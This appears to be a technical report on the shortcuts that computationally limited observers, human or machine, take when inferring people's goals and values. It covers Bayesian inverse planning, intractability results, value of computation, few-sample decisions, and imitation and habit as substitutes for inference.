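# What shortcuts resource-bounded agents take when inferring human values

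## Why inferring a person's values exactly costs too much

Value inference means working out what a person wants or cares about from what they do, say or rate. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. For example, a waiter guesses whether a couple would like to talk or be left alone, and a colleague gathers from two declined invitations that a third would be unwelcome. Economists do it when they estimate preferences from purchases, and engineers build robots and language models that attempt it. In this report, the *observer* is the person or machine doing the inferring.

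Behaviour alone never determines what a person values. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have dropped a letter in a mailbox and be hurrying to her next errand, or she may simply move erratically. To choose among these explanations, an observer needs some idea of what people tend to want and how wants lead to actions. The exact method for combining the two can be written in two lines of mathematics, but applying it to a life of ordinary complexity takes more computation than anyone has, so every real observer takes shortcuts. Some shortcuts introduce small random errors. Others cause *systematic misreading*, an error about someone's values that has a predictable direction and that more data of the same kind does not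 remove.

### Goals, preferences and values

A goal is a state of the world that someone is trying to bring about now, such as being in Lisbon by Friday. A preference is a ranking that holds across situations, such as cheap flights over fast ones. Values underlie preferences and include moral convictions. The person who books the cheap flight may think waste is wrong, or may be saving to support a parent. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, general preferences produce a new goal in each situation.

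Most experiments on the subject measure inferences about goals or preferences, and few measure inferences about moral values. This gap matters because an observer who knows that someone prefers cheap flights still cannot predict what that person will book when an employer pays. The person will probably still book the cheap flight if they hate waste, but will probably switch if they were only short of money.

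Researchers usually represent a person's goals, preferences and values in the same way, as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. A goal is then a very simple reward function. In the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, for example, each move has a small negative reward until the walker reaches the goal, and zero reward after that.

### The full calculation

*Inverse planning* means inferring what someone wants by asking which wants would have made the observed actions sensible. Planning runs from wants to actions, and inverse planning runs the same machinery backwards. In the Bayesian version, the observer starts with a *prior*, a probability for each candidate reward function before any evidence comes in. The observer also needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person with given values turns them into actions. The choice model supplies the *likelihood*,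 which is the probability of the observed action if a particular candidate were true. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood, and the result is the *posterior*, the observer's belief after the evidence:

$$P(R \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid R, s)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(a \mid R', s)\,P(R')}$$

Here $R$ is a candidate reward function, $a$ is the action, and $s$ is the situation, including the available options. The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate and makes the probabilities add up to one. When the observer sees several choices, the posterior after each choice becomes the prior for the next.

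The usual choice model is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which a person picks better options exponentially more often:

$$P(a \mid R, s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}$$

$Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward a person with reward function $R$ can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting sensibly afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the best action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come to choose the best action almost always. Real people depart from this pattern, sometimes in regular ways, so the choice model is itself a source of error.

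With a low $\beta$, a model can also explain almost any behaviour as noise. In the simplest model that Baker and colleagues tested, the running woman has one fixed destination, so only noise can explain her turn. Their richer models can explain it by a change of destination or a stop on the way, but they give the observer more hypotheses to check.

### A traveller and two flights

Suppose a traveller books one of two flights, one cheap and slow, the other fast and expensive. The observer considers only two hypotheses, that the traveller values money or that the traveller values time. Under each hypothesis, the preferred flight is worth one unit more than the other. $\beta$ is 1, and the prior gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2.

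If the traveller values money, Boltzmann rationality gives the cheap flight a probability of $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73. If the traveller values time, the cheap flight gets the remaining 0.27. The traveller books the cheap one, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{money} \mid \text{cheap}) = \frac{0.73 \times 0.5}{0.73 \times 0.5 + 0.27 \times 0.5} \approx 0.73$$

Each further cheap booking multiplies the odds that the person values money by $e$, about 2.72. After three bookings the odds are $e^3$, or roughly 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.95.

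These results depend heavily on the observer's assumptions. An observer who started with a probability of only 0.2 on money would reach 0.40 after one cheap booking and 0.83 after three. An observer who assumed the traveller chose very reliably, with $\beta$ at 3, would reach 0.95 after a single booking. Because $\beta$ enters the formula only multiplied by the difference in reward, an observer cannot tell from these bookings whether the traveller is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one.

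### Counting the work

Two candidates, two options and no planning: a pocket calculator is enough. Real cases grow in several directions at once.

People who book flights care about price and duration, but also about legroom, emissions, safety and arrival time. An observer who allows ten such considerations, each with five possible weights, has $5^{10}$ reward functions to compare, nearly ten million. To compute $Q$, the value of a booking, the observer also has to work out how the rest of the trip would go. Ten decisions with three options each make 59,049 possible courses of action. The traveller has to plan only once, using their actual preferences, but the observer has to plan for every candidate reward function, which is a large part of why inverse planning is harder than planning.

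Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, write down the cost for an observer who caps the planning. They assume that the person thinks ahead only within a budget of $B$ steps of search at each of $T$ moves. With $G$ candidate goals, exact inference then takes work proportional to

$$G \times B \times T$$

The work grows in proportion to the number of goals, $G$, but $G$ may itself grow exponentially with something else, as it did with the ten considerations above. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied a game called Block Words, in which the observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell from 150 to 800 English words. With 800 words, a budget of 100 and ten moves, the product is 800,000 steps of search, yet people follow the game as it is played.

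People apparently use a method that takes less computation than exact inference. When they inferred goals in a word game, their guesses were closer to those of a model that kept at most two candidate words at a time than to those of exact inference over every word. This sampling method was reportedly about as accurate as exact inference, and it did better once there was a penalty for each candidate considered. The finding is about goals, but the space of possible values is far larger, so the need to save computation is probably at least as great when inferring values.

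The observer also doesn't know what the person believes. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people an animated student who leaves an office for lunch, walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck had come that day, and that he had probably expected to find one behind the building. To infer this, an observer has to consider desires and beliefs together. With ten degrees of liking for each of three trucks and ten possible starting beliefs, there are 10,000 combinations, and the observer has to work out a plan for each. Other circumstances multiply the number of combinations in the same way, and van Rooij, Haselager and Bekkering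 name this dependence on context as a major source of intractability.

### When no fast method exists

A calculation that involves large numbers may still be feasible, since a clever algorithm might avoid most of the work. In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2013) examined whether goal inference has such an algorithm. In general it does not, unless a very widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

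In the maze models of Baker and colleagues, a walker pursues one goal at a time, out of three marked on a small grid. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, showed that exact inference in those models is *tractable*, meaning that the time it takes grows only as a fixed power of the size of the input. Exact inference gets harder when a person may pursue several goals at once, because the observer has to weigh combinations of goals. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble, watches him discard a sour apple and then sees him eat a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. She has six combinations to weigh, from three degrees of hunger and a yes or no for sweetness. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of goals, reaching $2^n$ for $n$ yes-or-no goals.

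Blokpoel proved that this version is *NP-hard*. A fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions one can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must set true-or-false switches to satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause lists settings for up to three switches and is satisfied if at least one of those settings holds. The proof turns each switch into a goal that the person either has or lacks, and each clause into an action that the person takes only if the clause is satisfied. An observer who finds a set of goals that accounts for every action has solved the puzzle.

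In *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017) compare two ways running time can grow with input size. If time grows as the square of the input size, an input of size 50 takes 25 milliseconds. If time doubles with every added element, the same input takes about 357 years, and an input of size 100 takes $4 \times 10^{17}$ years.

Blokpoel and colleagues also looked for restrictions that would reduce the computation required. In the table, "settings" are the values one goal can take (three for the boy's hunger), and "ambiguity" is the probability that the most likely explanation is wrong. In their example, "a little hungry and wants something sweet" has a probability of 0.6, so the ambiguity is 0.4.

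| What is small | Exact goal inference |
|---|---|
| Actions observed, actions available at each step, number of goals | Still intractable |
| Actions observed, actions available at each step, settings per goal | Still intractable |
| Number of goals, settings per goal | Tractable |
| Ambiguity, settings per goal | Tractable |

Watching fewer actions doesn't make exact inference easier. Blokpoel showed that even a single action can encode an entire 3SAT puzzle.

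Both tractable cases need few settings per goal, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found nothing that guarantees this. They examined *mindshaping*, the hypothesis that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and so easier to interpret. Norms might limit how many goals people pursue at once, or make actions less ambiguous. But a community can share all its intentions and still have a huge number of them, and picking out the few that are relevant is also a notoriously hard problem.

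Approximation does not solve the problem in general. Blokpoel cites an earlier proof that even approximating the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network is intractable. A fast shortcut therefore has to rely on some helpful structure in the problem, and an observer who uses one is assuming that the structure is there.

Some cognitive scientists think this is a pseudoproblem, because people do not perform these calculations and only behave as if they did. van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) examine this objection in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. If "as if" means giving the exact answer in every case, the objection fails, because NP-hardness is a property of the mapping from questions to answers and so applies to any process that produces those answers. If people match the exact answer only in some cases, the objection stands, but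 its defenders must then explain which cases. A better objection is that NP-hardness describes the worst instances, which may rarely occur in everyday life. Blokpoel leaves this as an open empirical question, which researchers could study by timing people on goals of varying ambiguity.

The proofs are about goals, but they also apply to values whenever the candidate values include such combinations of yes-or-no concerns, because a general problem is at least as hard as any of its special cases.

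### Whose limits?

The traveller and the observer inferring the traveller's values both have limited computing power, and their limits are easy to confuse. The traveller may be tired and look only at the first page of search results. These limits belong in the choice model because they affect how the traveller's wants turn into actions. The observer's limits, such as having no time to consider ten million reward functions, determine how much of the calculation the observer can do.

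More computing power does not correct mistakes about the traveller's limits. Suppose an observer with unlimited computing power wrongly assumes that the traveller saw every flight on offer. If a fast, cheap flight was always on the second page, the observer will grow steadily more confident that the traveller dislikes something about it. This mismatch between the observer's assumptions about the person and the truth is called *misspecification*, and extra computation only makes the wrong answer more precise. Extra computation does help an observer who has a perfect model of the traveller but time to test only two candidates, since that observer may go wrong by never considering the right one.

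For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the budget $B$ describes how hard the person thinks at each move, and it also sets how much work the observer must do to simulate that thinking. Treating people as limited planners therefore saves the observer effort, and it may also be accurate. Larger budgets fitted people's guesses better, but the researchers settled on 100 to keep the running time reasonable. Other limits of the person add to the observer's work. If the observer does not know the traveller's $\beta$, or which flights the traveller saw, each unknown multiplies the number of hypotheses to consider.

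### Bounded rationality and where to save

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), proposed to replace the perfectly calculating agent of economic theory with one whose choices fit the information and computing power it really has. This is *bounded rationality*. Simon's agent may sell a house to the first bidder who offers an acceptable price, without working out the best possible moment to sell. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak later put a number on the human predicament, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells: 140 logically independent beliefs yield about $1.4 \times 10^{42}$ items to check for consistency, or 20 billion years of work for a very fast supercomputer. (The encyclopedia calls the items pairs of beliefs. The figure is really the number of true-or-false combinations, $2^{140}$.)

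*Resource rationality*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), turns Simon's idea into a standard: make the best use of limited computation, weighing the benefit of computing more against the resources that takes. By that standard, a crude method can be the right one. In Block Words, if checking a guess against a simulated plan takes enough computation, an observer does better to guess from the visible letters alone. Rich, Blokpoel, de Haan and van Rooij (2020) argue, in an abstract on PhilPeople, that resource rationality only moves the intractability to the level of evolution. Finding a good shortcut is itself a search, and if evolution did the searching, one still has to explain how that search was tractable.

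An observer who accepts that some shortcut is unavoidable can save work at these points:

1. Set a budget, and stop when one more step of thinking would improve the decision by less than it costs.
2. Skip the inference altogether and go by imitation, habit, role or rule.
3. Shorten the list of candidate values, which lowers $G$.
4. Assume that the person knows and wants roughly what the observer does, which takes beliefs off the list of unknowns.
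5. Read the choice without its circumstances, which drops $s$ from the formula.
6. Adopt a simple choice model, such as Boltzmann rationality with one $\beta$ for everybody.
7. Simulate shorter plans, which lowers $B$.
8. Train a model to jump from evidence to conclusion, and so pay for most of the computation once and reuse it.

Checking the conclusion against fresh choices adds to the bill, so an observer in a hurry has a reason to skip that as well.

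## Deciding how much computation an inference deserves

A travel agent can hold one seat for a client, on either a cheap, slow flight or an expensive, fast one. The client isn't answering her phone, so the agent has to guess from her past bookings whether she cares more about money or time. The agent could guess immediately or spend the morning studying those bookings. Studying them makes sense only if it might change which seat the agent holds and the better chance of choosing the right one is worth a morning's work.

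### The value of one more step

Suppose exact inference would give one reading of the client a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. The agent has no time to carry it out and does not know which reading it would favour. But the agent can still draw a *sample*, one hypothesis picked at random in proportion to its probability. Standard algorithms can do this without knowing the probabilities in advance, because they compare a few hypotheses at a time and never compute the full sum in Bayes' rule.

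An agent who guesses blindly is right half the time. A single sample gives the favoured reading with probability 0.7, and that reading is true with probability 0.7, so an agent who acts on one sample is right with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. If the right seat is worth 1 and the wrong seat 0, the first sample adds 0.08 to the expected value, before any deduction for the computation used to draw it.

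The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald generalised this subtraction in 1991. Their *value of computation*, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates, is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the thinking that produces it:

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a U(a \mid b')\Big] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$$

Here $b$ is the observer's current belief, $c$ is the computation under consideration, and $U(a \mid b)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ given belief $b$. The belief the observer will hold when it stops, after doing $c$ and then continuing in the best possible way, is $b'$. The cost covers $c$ and everything that follows it. Stopping at once has a value of zero, so the observer should keep computing while some computation has a positive value and act as soon as none does.

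Deciding what to think about, and for how long, is *metareasoning*. Doing it properly takes a lot of computation, because to work out $b'$ the observer has to foresee every result that $c$ might have, every computation that might follow each result, and so on to the end. This is itself a planning problem, and often a bigger one than the original decision. In practice, the observer therefore looks one step ahead, evaluating $c$ as if it had to act immediately afterwards. In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), for example, a planning program repeatedly picks the computation with the highest value, and stops when no value is positive or when it has done a fixed number of computations.

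Looking only one step ahead can make the travel agent stop sampling too early. A second sample either agrees with the first, which leaves the agent's choice unchanged, or disagrees, which creates a tie that the agent may as well break by tossing a coin. Overall, the agent is still right with probability 0.58. An agent who looks one step ahead therefore sees no gain in a second sample and stops, however little computation a sample takes. Three samples would raise the probability to 0.61, because the second and third together can outvote the first.

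Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain in *Selecting Computations* that changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also proved that an ideal observer would keep thinking whenever an observer who looks one step ahead would, so looking only one step ahead can cause too little thought but never too much. They propose a less drastic simplification, the "blinkered" policy, in which the observer looks several computations ahead but considers only one option at a time.

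Hay and colleagues showed that the average number of computations an ideal agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the travel agent, knowing which reading is favoured would raise the probability of being right from 0.5 to 0.7, so the value of perfect information is 0.2. If the cost of each sample is 0.02, an ideal agent draws at most ten on average. A single case can still exceed any limit, because mixed samples can keep returning the agent to a tie, where another sample is as valuable as it was at the start.

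### Acting on one sample

In many experiments, people's judgments match Bayesian inference on average, while each individual seems to rely on one or a few samples. For instance, when researchers told people that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked for its total baking time, the answers were spread out much like the posterior and did not cluster around its best single answer. Statisticians often want hundreds or thousands of samples before they trust an estimate. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked whether a few might still be enough for a good decision.

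Their observer draws a fixed number of samples, $k$, and takes the option that the majority supports. If $p$ is the posterior probability of the better option, the majority supports it with probability $q$, and the observer is right with probability

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p), \qquad q = \sum_{i > k/2} \binom{k}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{k-i} \quad (k \text{ odd})$$

For the travel agent, $p$ is 0.7. The last two columns of the table subtract a cost per sample of 0.02 and 0.002 of the stake, respectively.

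| Samples | Probability of being right | Net of cost at 0.02 | Net of cost at 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 15 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Exact inference would be right with probability 0.70. An agent that has to fix the number of samples in advance does best with one sample under the higher sampling penalty and fifteen under the lower one.

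An agent that can stop at any point does somewhat better. At 0.002, sampling until one reading leads by five takes about twelve samples on average and gives the right answer 69% of the time. Even at 0.02, waiting for a lead of two does slightly better than taking a single sample, at 0.57 against 0.56.

The example is a hard case for a single sample. When $p$ is close to 0.5, no amount of sampling helps much, and when it is close to 1, the first sample is almost always right. Vul and colleagues found that extra samples help most when $p$ is around 0.7. Averaged evenly over all values of $p$ from 0.5 to 1, one sample gives the right answer two-thirds of the time and exact inference three-quarters. One sample therefore achieves two-thirds of the improvement that exact inference makes over blind guessing.

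The case for taking few samples is stronger when sampling takes time that the observer could spend on other decisions. For example, someone might have 100 seconds, need one second to act on each choice, and earn a dollar for each correct one. If they guess at random, they can make 100 choices and expect to earn $50. If a sample also takes a second, drawing one per choice leaves time for only 50 choices, and they would have to get every one right to earn as much.

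The best number of samples depends on how long acting takes compared with drawing a sample. Vul and colleagues found that when a right choice gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than 10 times as long as sampling. When a wrong choice loses nothing, even one sample is worth taking only if acting takes at least twice as long as sampling. The best number also rises with the number of options. In tests with up to 32 options, it reached 75 when sampling was very fast relative to acting, but one sample was still best over a wide range of relative speeds.

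All this assumes that the observer has many similar decisions to make and can use the time saved on one for the next. That roughly describes a shop assistant who sizes up 200 customers a day, but someone deciding what treatment an unconscious parent would have wanted has no similar decisions over which a mistake could average out.

Vul and colleagues also assume that the observer can draw independent samples from the correct posterior, but even approximate inference can be intractable. If drawing one such sample of a person's motives requires a long search, a single sample may take a lot of computation.

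A one-sample observer's errors are random at first, since another travel agent, or the same one on another day, might draw the other reading. But the errors can persist if the observer keeps using the same sample. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues discuss, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test objects. Their answers were consistent with each person adopting one or a few rules and applying them throughout. The experiment tested judgments about objects, but if people judge each other the same way, an agent who once draws "values time" will use that reading to interpret the client's next five bookings.

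### When more is at stake

The table gives the effort per sample as a fraction of the stake. A drop from 0.02 to 0.002 can therefore mean that each sample takes the agent the same effort but ten times as much depends on the seat. The best fixed number of samples then rises from one to fifteen, so a quick inference that is sensible for a plane seat can be negligent in a custody dispute.

People seem to adjust in this direction. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 experiments in which participants repeatedly predicted which of several outcomes would occur, and estimated from their choices how many samples each decision had used. The estimates were higher in experiments where participants had more money to gain by always picking the most likely outcome, with a correlation of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The experiments also differed in other ways, and they were about betting, so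 they are only indirect evidence about how carefully people interpret each other.

For the travel agent, more computation stops helping at 0.70, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the evidence and more sampling can't remove it. If the stakes justify more effort, the agent should gather new evidence, for instance by calling the client again.

High-stakes decisions often have lopsided payoffs too, and then an agent should not simply follow the majority of its samples. Suppose a dinner host is considering telling a joke about a guest's late brother. The guest will laugh with probability 0.95 and be deeply hurt with probability 0.05. A laugh has a value of 1, and hurting the guest has a value of -50. The expected value of telling the joke is $0.95 - 2.5 = -1.55$, so the host should keep quiet. But a host who imagines a single reaction, drawn in proportion to its probability, imagines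 laughter 95% of the time and tells the joke. Even a host who imagines ten reactions would miss the bad one about 60% of the time. Vul and colleagues, citing a statistics textbook, note that 100 samples are often enough for reasonable inference, but that it may take 2,500 or more to avoid discounting rare events.

A limited observer can get around this by imagining extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. According to *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making*, this bias could be a rational use of limited time, and may explain why such events come to mind so easily and carry so much weight. A host who thinks this way would probably notice the danger in the joke, but might also overestimate how often guests take offence, a systematic error that would still help the host choose well.

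### Deriving heuristics from costs

The number of samples is only one thing an observer can adjust. Lieder and Griffiths apply the same trade-off to entire procedures. The best heuristic $h^*$ is the one with the highest expected payoff after subtracting the cost of running it:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h} \; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid h]$$

The formula maximizes over the heuristics that the particular brain or machine can execute. Psychologists have usually found heuristics by watching people and naming what they saw. With this formula, a researcher can instead specify the task and the penalty for computation, compute the best heuristic, and check whether people use it.

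Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, did this on a large scale. Participants chose among six gambles, each of which paid a different amount under each of four possible outcomes. A table showed the probability of each outcome but hid the 24 payoffs. Participants paid a fixed fee for each click, which revealed one payoff, so the researchers could see every step of information gathering. The researchers varied the fee, the size of the payoffs, and how unequal the probabilities were, creating 50 conditions with 2,368 participants in total.

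To find the best strategy for each condition, they modeled deliberation as a sequence of choices in which the player either pays for another click or stops and chooses a gamble. A learning algorithm then searched for the policy with the highest earnings after fees. It scored each click by combining the one-step value with the value of perfect information, which reduces the tendency to stop too early.

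The algorithm rediscovered two strategies that psychologists already knew. In *take-the-best*, the player looks only at what each gamble pays under the most probable outcome. In the *weighted-additive* strategy, the player uncovers almost everything and calculates expected payoffs. The algorithm also found two strategies that nobody had described. In one, the player goes through the payoffs under the most probable outcome and stops at the first that is good enough. In the other, the player starts with the most probable outcome, then checks the second most probable outcome for the most promising gambles.

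People used all four strategies, mostly in suitable situations. They used take-the-best more when one outcome was much likelier than the rest. When the stakes rose, they moved from the strategy that gathers the least information towards the one that gathers more. But they gathered too little information overall and sometimes picked a gamble without clicking at all, which the computed strategy never did.

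Four related experiments applied the method to planning. Participants steered a spider through a web in which each spot held a gain or a loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, they could click on a spot to reveal its value, though in the basic version each click meant a three-second wait. Exploring the most promising path first was nearly optimal in some webs and poor in others. Participants changed their approach to suit the web, and no single heuristic described their clicks. They also tended to inspect spots in the order the spider would reach them, which the calculation did not predict. Other researchers have derived familiar biases in the same way, including anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a starting guess.

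These participants were choosing for themselves and didn't have to infer what anyone else wanted, but the same method applies to value inference if candidate reward functions replace gambles and simulated plans replace clicks. By analogy with the frugal strategy, an observer would try the most likely explanation first and stop at the first one that fits well enough. This would bias the observer towards explanations tried early. For example, a travel agent who always starts with "values money" will accept that explanation for a client who took the cheap flight because it landed in time for her daughter's recital.

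### Can any bias be called rational?

In their commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that if researchers can freely choose the penalties for computation, almost any behaviour is optimal under some choice. Misreading a friend after two seconds' thought counts as rational if the penalty for a third second is high enough. Researchers can also choose what to treat as a limit, and they assume limited time in studies of decisions, limited storage in studies of memory and limited effort in studies of language. Bates, Sims and Jacobs warn of overfitting and "just-so" theorizing, and would use the same limit in every domain, namely the amount of information that a mental channel can carry.

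Davis and Marcus go further in another of the commentaries. They point out that a brain's architecture constrains whatever it does, so in the limit the claim of optimality is empty. Less vague versions of the claim face counterexamples such as drunk drivers, parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord, and people who die taking selfies.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers have to support each assumed limit with evidence or test it. They think information capacity is too narrow, because some limits concern how much computation a person can do with what is already in mind. As for the selfies, they argue that researchers should judge a mental procedure by its average performance over all the situations a person meets, so individual disasters do not refute it. They also deny that they set out to prove people rational. They assume optimality to help generate hypotheses about how the mind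 works. They concede that identifying the real limits remains a bottleneck. Dimov, another commentator, suggests taking the limits from models of the whole mind that researchers have already tested on hundreds of tasks.

The reply is convincing when the costs were set beforehand. In the gambling experiment, Krueger and colleagues set the fee for each click, so people's behaviour could differ from the prediction, and it partly did. The direction of the error also varies between tasks. In perceptual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people gather more evidence than the best trade-off requires.

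The defence of snap judgments is weaker for everyday judgments about other people. *One and Done?* considers a wide range of assumptions about how much time or effort a sample takes, but does not measure how much it takes to imagine someone's motives. It therefore shows that a snap judgment can be rational, but not whether any particular one is.

### The cost of choosing a strategy

Deciding how long to think itself takes computation. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that whatever an observer uses for metareasoning is no longer available for solving the problem, so the observer also has to decide how to divide its budget between the two. That decision takes computation as well, and so does deciding how much to spend on it. If every level needs its own cost-benefit analysis, the travel agent never starts on the client's file.

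Lieder and Griffiths answer that people do not perform this optimization. Evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of it, leaving a simple rule that a person follows without knowing why it is good. Rich and colleagues' objection that evolution would then have faced an intractable search still applies, but it counts against the claim that the resulting rules are optimal, which Lieder and Griffiths do not insist on. They write that the processes that adapt people to their surroundings also have limits, so people may have to rely on "heuristics for choosing heuristics".

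Colombo, in another commentary, objects that this leaves no way to tell a mistake from a sensible shortcut. For example, it is unclear whether an observer has made an error if they pick a poor strategy using a reasonable rule for picking strategies. In their response, Lieder and Griffiths propose to judge the rule by the same standard, which is whether it makes the best use of the resources that go into picking. Even an observer who meets this standard will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes overthink. The theory is supposed to predict when each will happen, which would make it testable, but Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that researchers still know little about how people select their strategies.

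The full analysis is feasible for some simple problems. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between one option of known value and another whose chance of success is unknown. They show that the time needed to compute the ideal stopping rule grows as $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the penalty for each computation. If the penalty falls to a tenth, finding the rule takes about a hundred times as much work, but only once for each kind of decision. A travel agency could calculate the table above in an afternoon, then tell its staff to go with their first impression on ordinary bookings and take longer over a honeymoon.

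## Copying, habits, roles and rules as substitutes for inferring values

A travel agent can book a seat without inferring what the client values. The agent can rebook the flight the client took last time, or apply an agency rule that business travellers get the earliest arrival. Either way, the agent looks up an answer instead of considering candidate reward functions and simulating plans. The result is often right, because most trips resemble earlier ones. But an agent who doesn't know why the client chose a flight won't notice when that reason no longer applies.

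### Copying the last choice

Psychologists distinguish *imitation*, repeating what another person did, from *emulation*, inferring the person's goal and pursuing it. Emulation is a form of inverse planning. In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O’Doherty (2019) built a task to find out when people use each.

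Participants had to learn which of three tokens, green, red or blue, was worth money. Slot machines dispensed the tokens, and the colours on each machine showed the odds of getting each token. On two-thirds of the trials, participants watched a video of another player who knew which token was valuable, and on the rest they played for themselves. The valuable token changed occasionally, without warning, and participants never saw what the other player earned. On every trial one of the three machines was out of service, which made it possible to tell the two strategies apart.

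Suppose the machines have these odds:

| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The player picks A over C and then, when A is unavailable, picks C over B. Only someone who wants green tokens would make both choices. The participant then chooses between A and C. A participant who has inferred the goal takes A, while one who copies the player's last choice takes C, which gives a green token only one time in five.

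Thirty people did the task in a brain scanner. Another thirty then repeated it, after the researchers had publicly registered their models and analyses. The best of the nine registered models ran both strategies side by side and mixed their predictions:

$$P(a) = \omega\, P_{\text{emulate}}(a) + (1-\omega)\, P_{\text{imitate}}(a)$$

The weight $\omega$ rises when goal inference becomes more reliable relative to imitation. A strategy is reliable if its current predictions have little uncertainty. Charpentier and colleagues tested the model on people whose data they hadn't used to fit it, and it correctly predicted 76.5% of choices in the first group and 74.9% in the second. The best imitation-only model predicted about 71% in both groups, and the best model with only goal inference about 68%. A later variant, in which imitation uses only the previous step, did as well as the full model in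 the first group and slightly better in the second (76.2%), so people apparently did much of their copying in this very simple way.

The researchers also made each strategy harder in some blocks of 30 trials. To hinder imitation, they changed the valuable token five times instead of once, so old choices soon went out of date. To hinder goal inference, they set the odds on each machine to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which made it harder to turn a known goal into a good choice. In the first group, $\omega$ averaged 0.60 when the token changed often and the odds were clear, and 0.47 when the token was stable and the odds were unclear. This shift is modest and partly built into the model that produced the weights. But the same pattern appeared when the two pure strategies were compared. Goal inference predicted choices better when the odds were clear, and imitation did better when they were unclear and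 the token was stable.

The brain scans suggest that people copy when goal inference is unreliable. In both groups, activity in several regions, including the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, tracked how reliable goal inference was at the time. Activity that seemed to track the reliability of imitation in the first group did not do so in the second. People may switch similarly between learning by watching others and learning from their own experience. *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* reports that participants favoured whichever source was more reliable at the time, though some adjusted much more than others.

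Participants in the slot-machine task knew that the player wanted the same token they did, an advantage that people who copy often lack elsewhere. Someone who copies a colleague's lunch order may not share the colleague's tastes. A travel agent who repeats a client's past choices avoids that problem, because those choices reflect the client's own wants, but the options may have changed. The client may have taken the 6 a.m. flight because the later one was full. Copying also gives no guidance about an option nobody has been seen to take, such as a new night train.

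### Treating an act as a habit

Sometimes a person repeats a choice out of habit, without deciding again. Psychologists describe planning and habit as separate systems. The planning system works out the consequences of each action, which is slow and takes effort. The habit system stores how well each action has worked and repeats the ones that worked well. It is fast, but it adjusts only when the person directly experiences a worse result.

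In a classic experiment, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats continued, although they presumably no longer wanted the food. An observer using inverse planning would infer that the extensively trained rats still wanted it.

The same mistake can badly distort an inference about a traveller. In the flight example, counting ten cheap bookings as ten separate decisions would raise the odds that the traveller values money to about 22,000 to 1. If the traveller decided only the first time and then clicked "book again", the odds should be nearer 2.7 to 1. The nine repeats carry some information, since habits form around actions that worked out well, but far less than nine new decisions would.

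An observer who recognises a habit can predict that the person will repeat it, without simulating any plan. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether people do this. In one experiment, 264 participants watched someone on a map go home from work by the shorter of two routes, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% expected the commuter to take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. Real commuters probably notice new shortcuts less often than these participants expected. In an earlier study of virtual mazes, which Gershman and colleagues cite, most people who had run a maze nine times missed half of the shortcuts that later opened.

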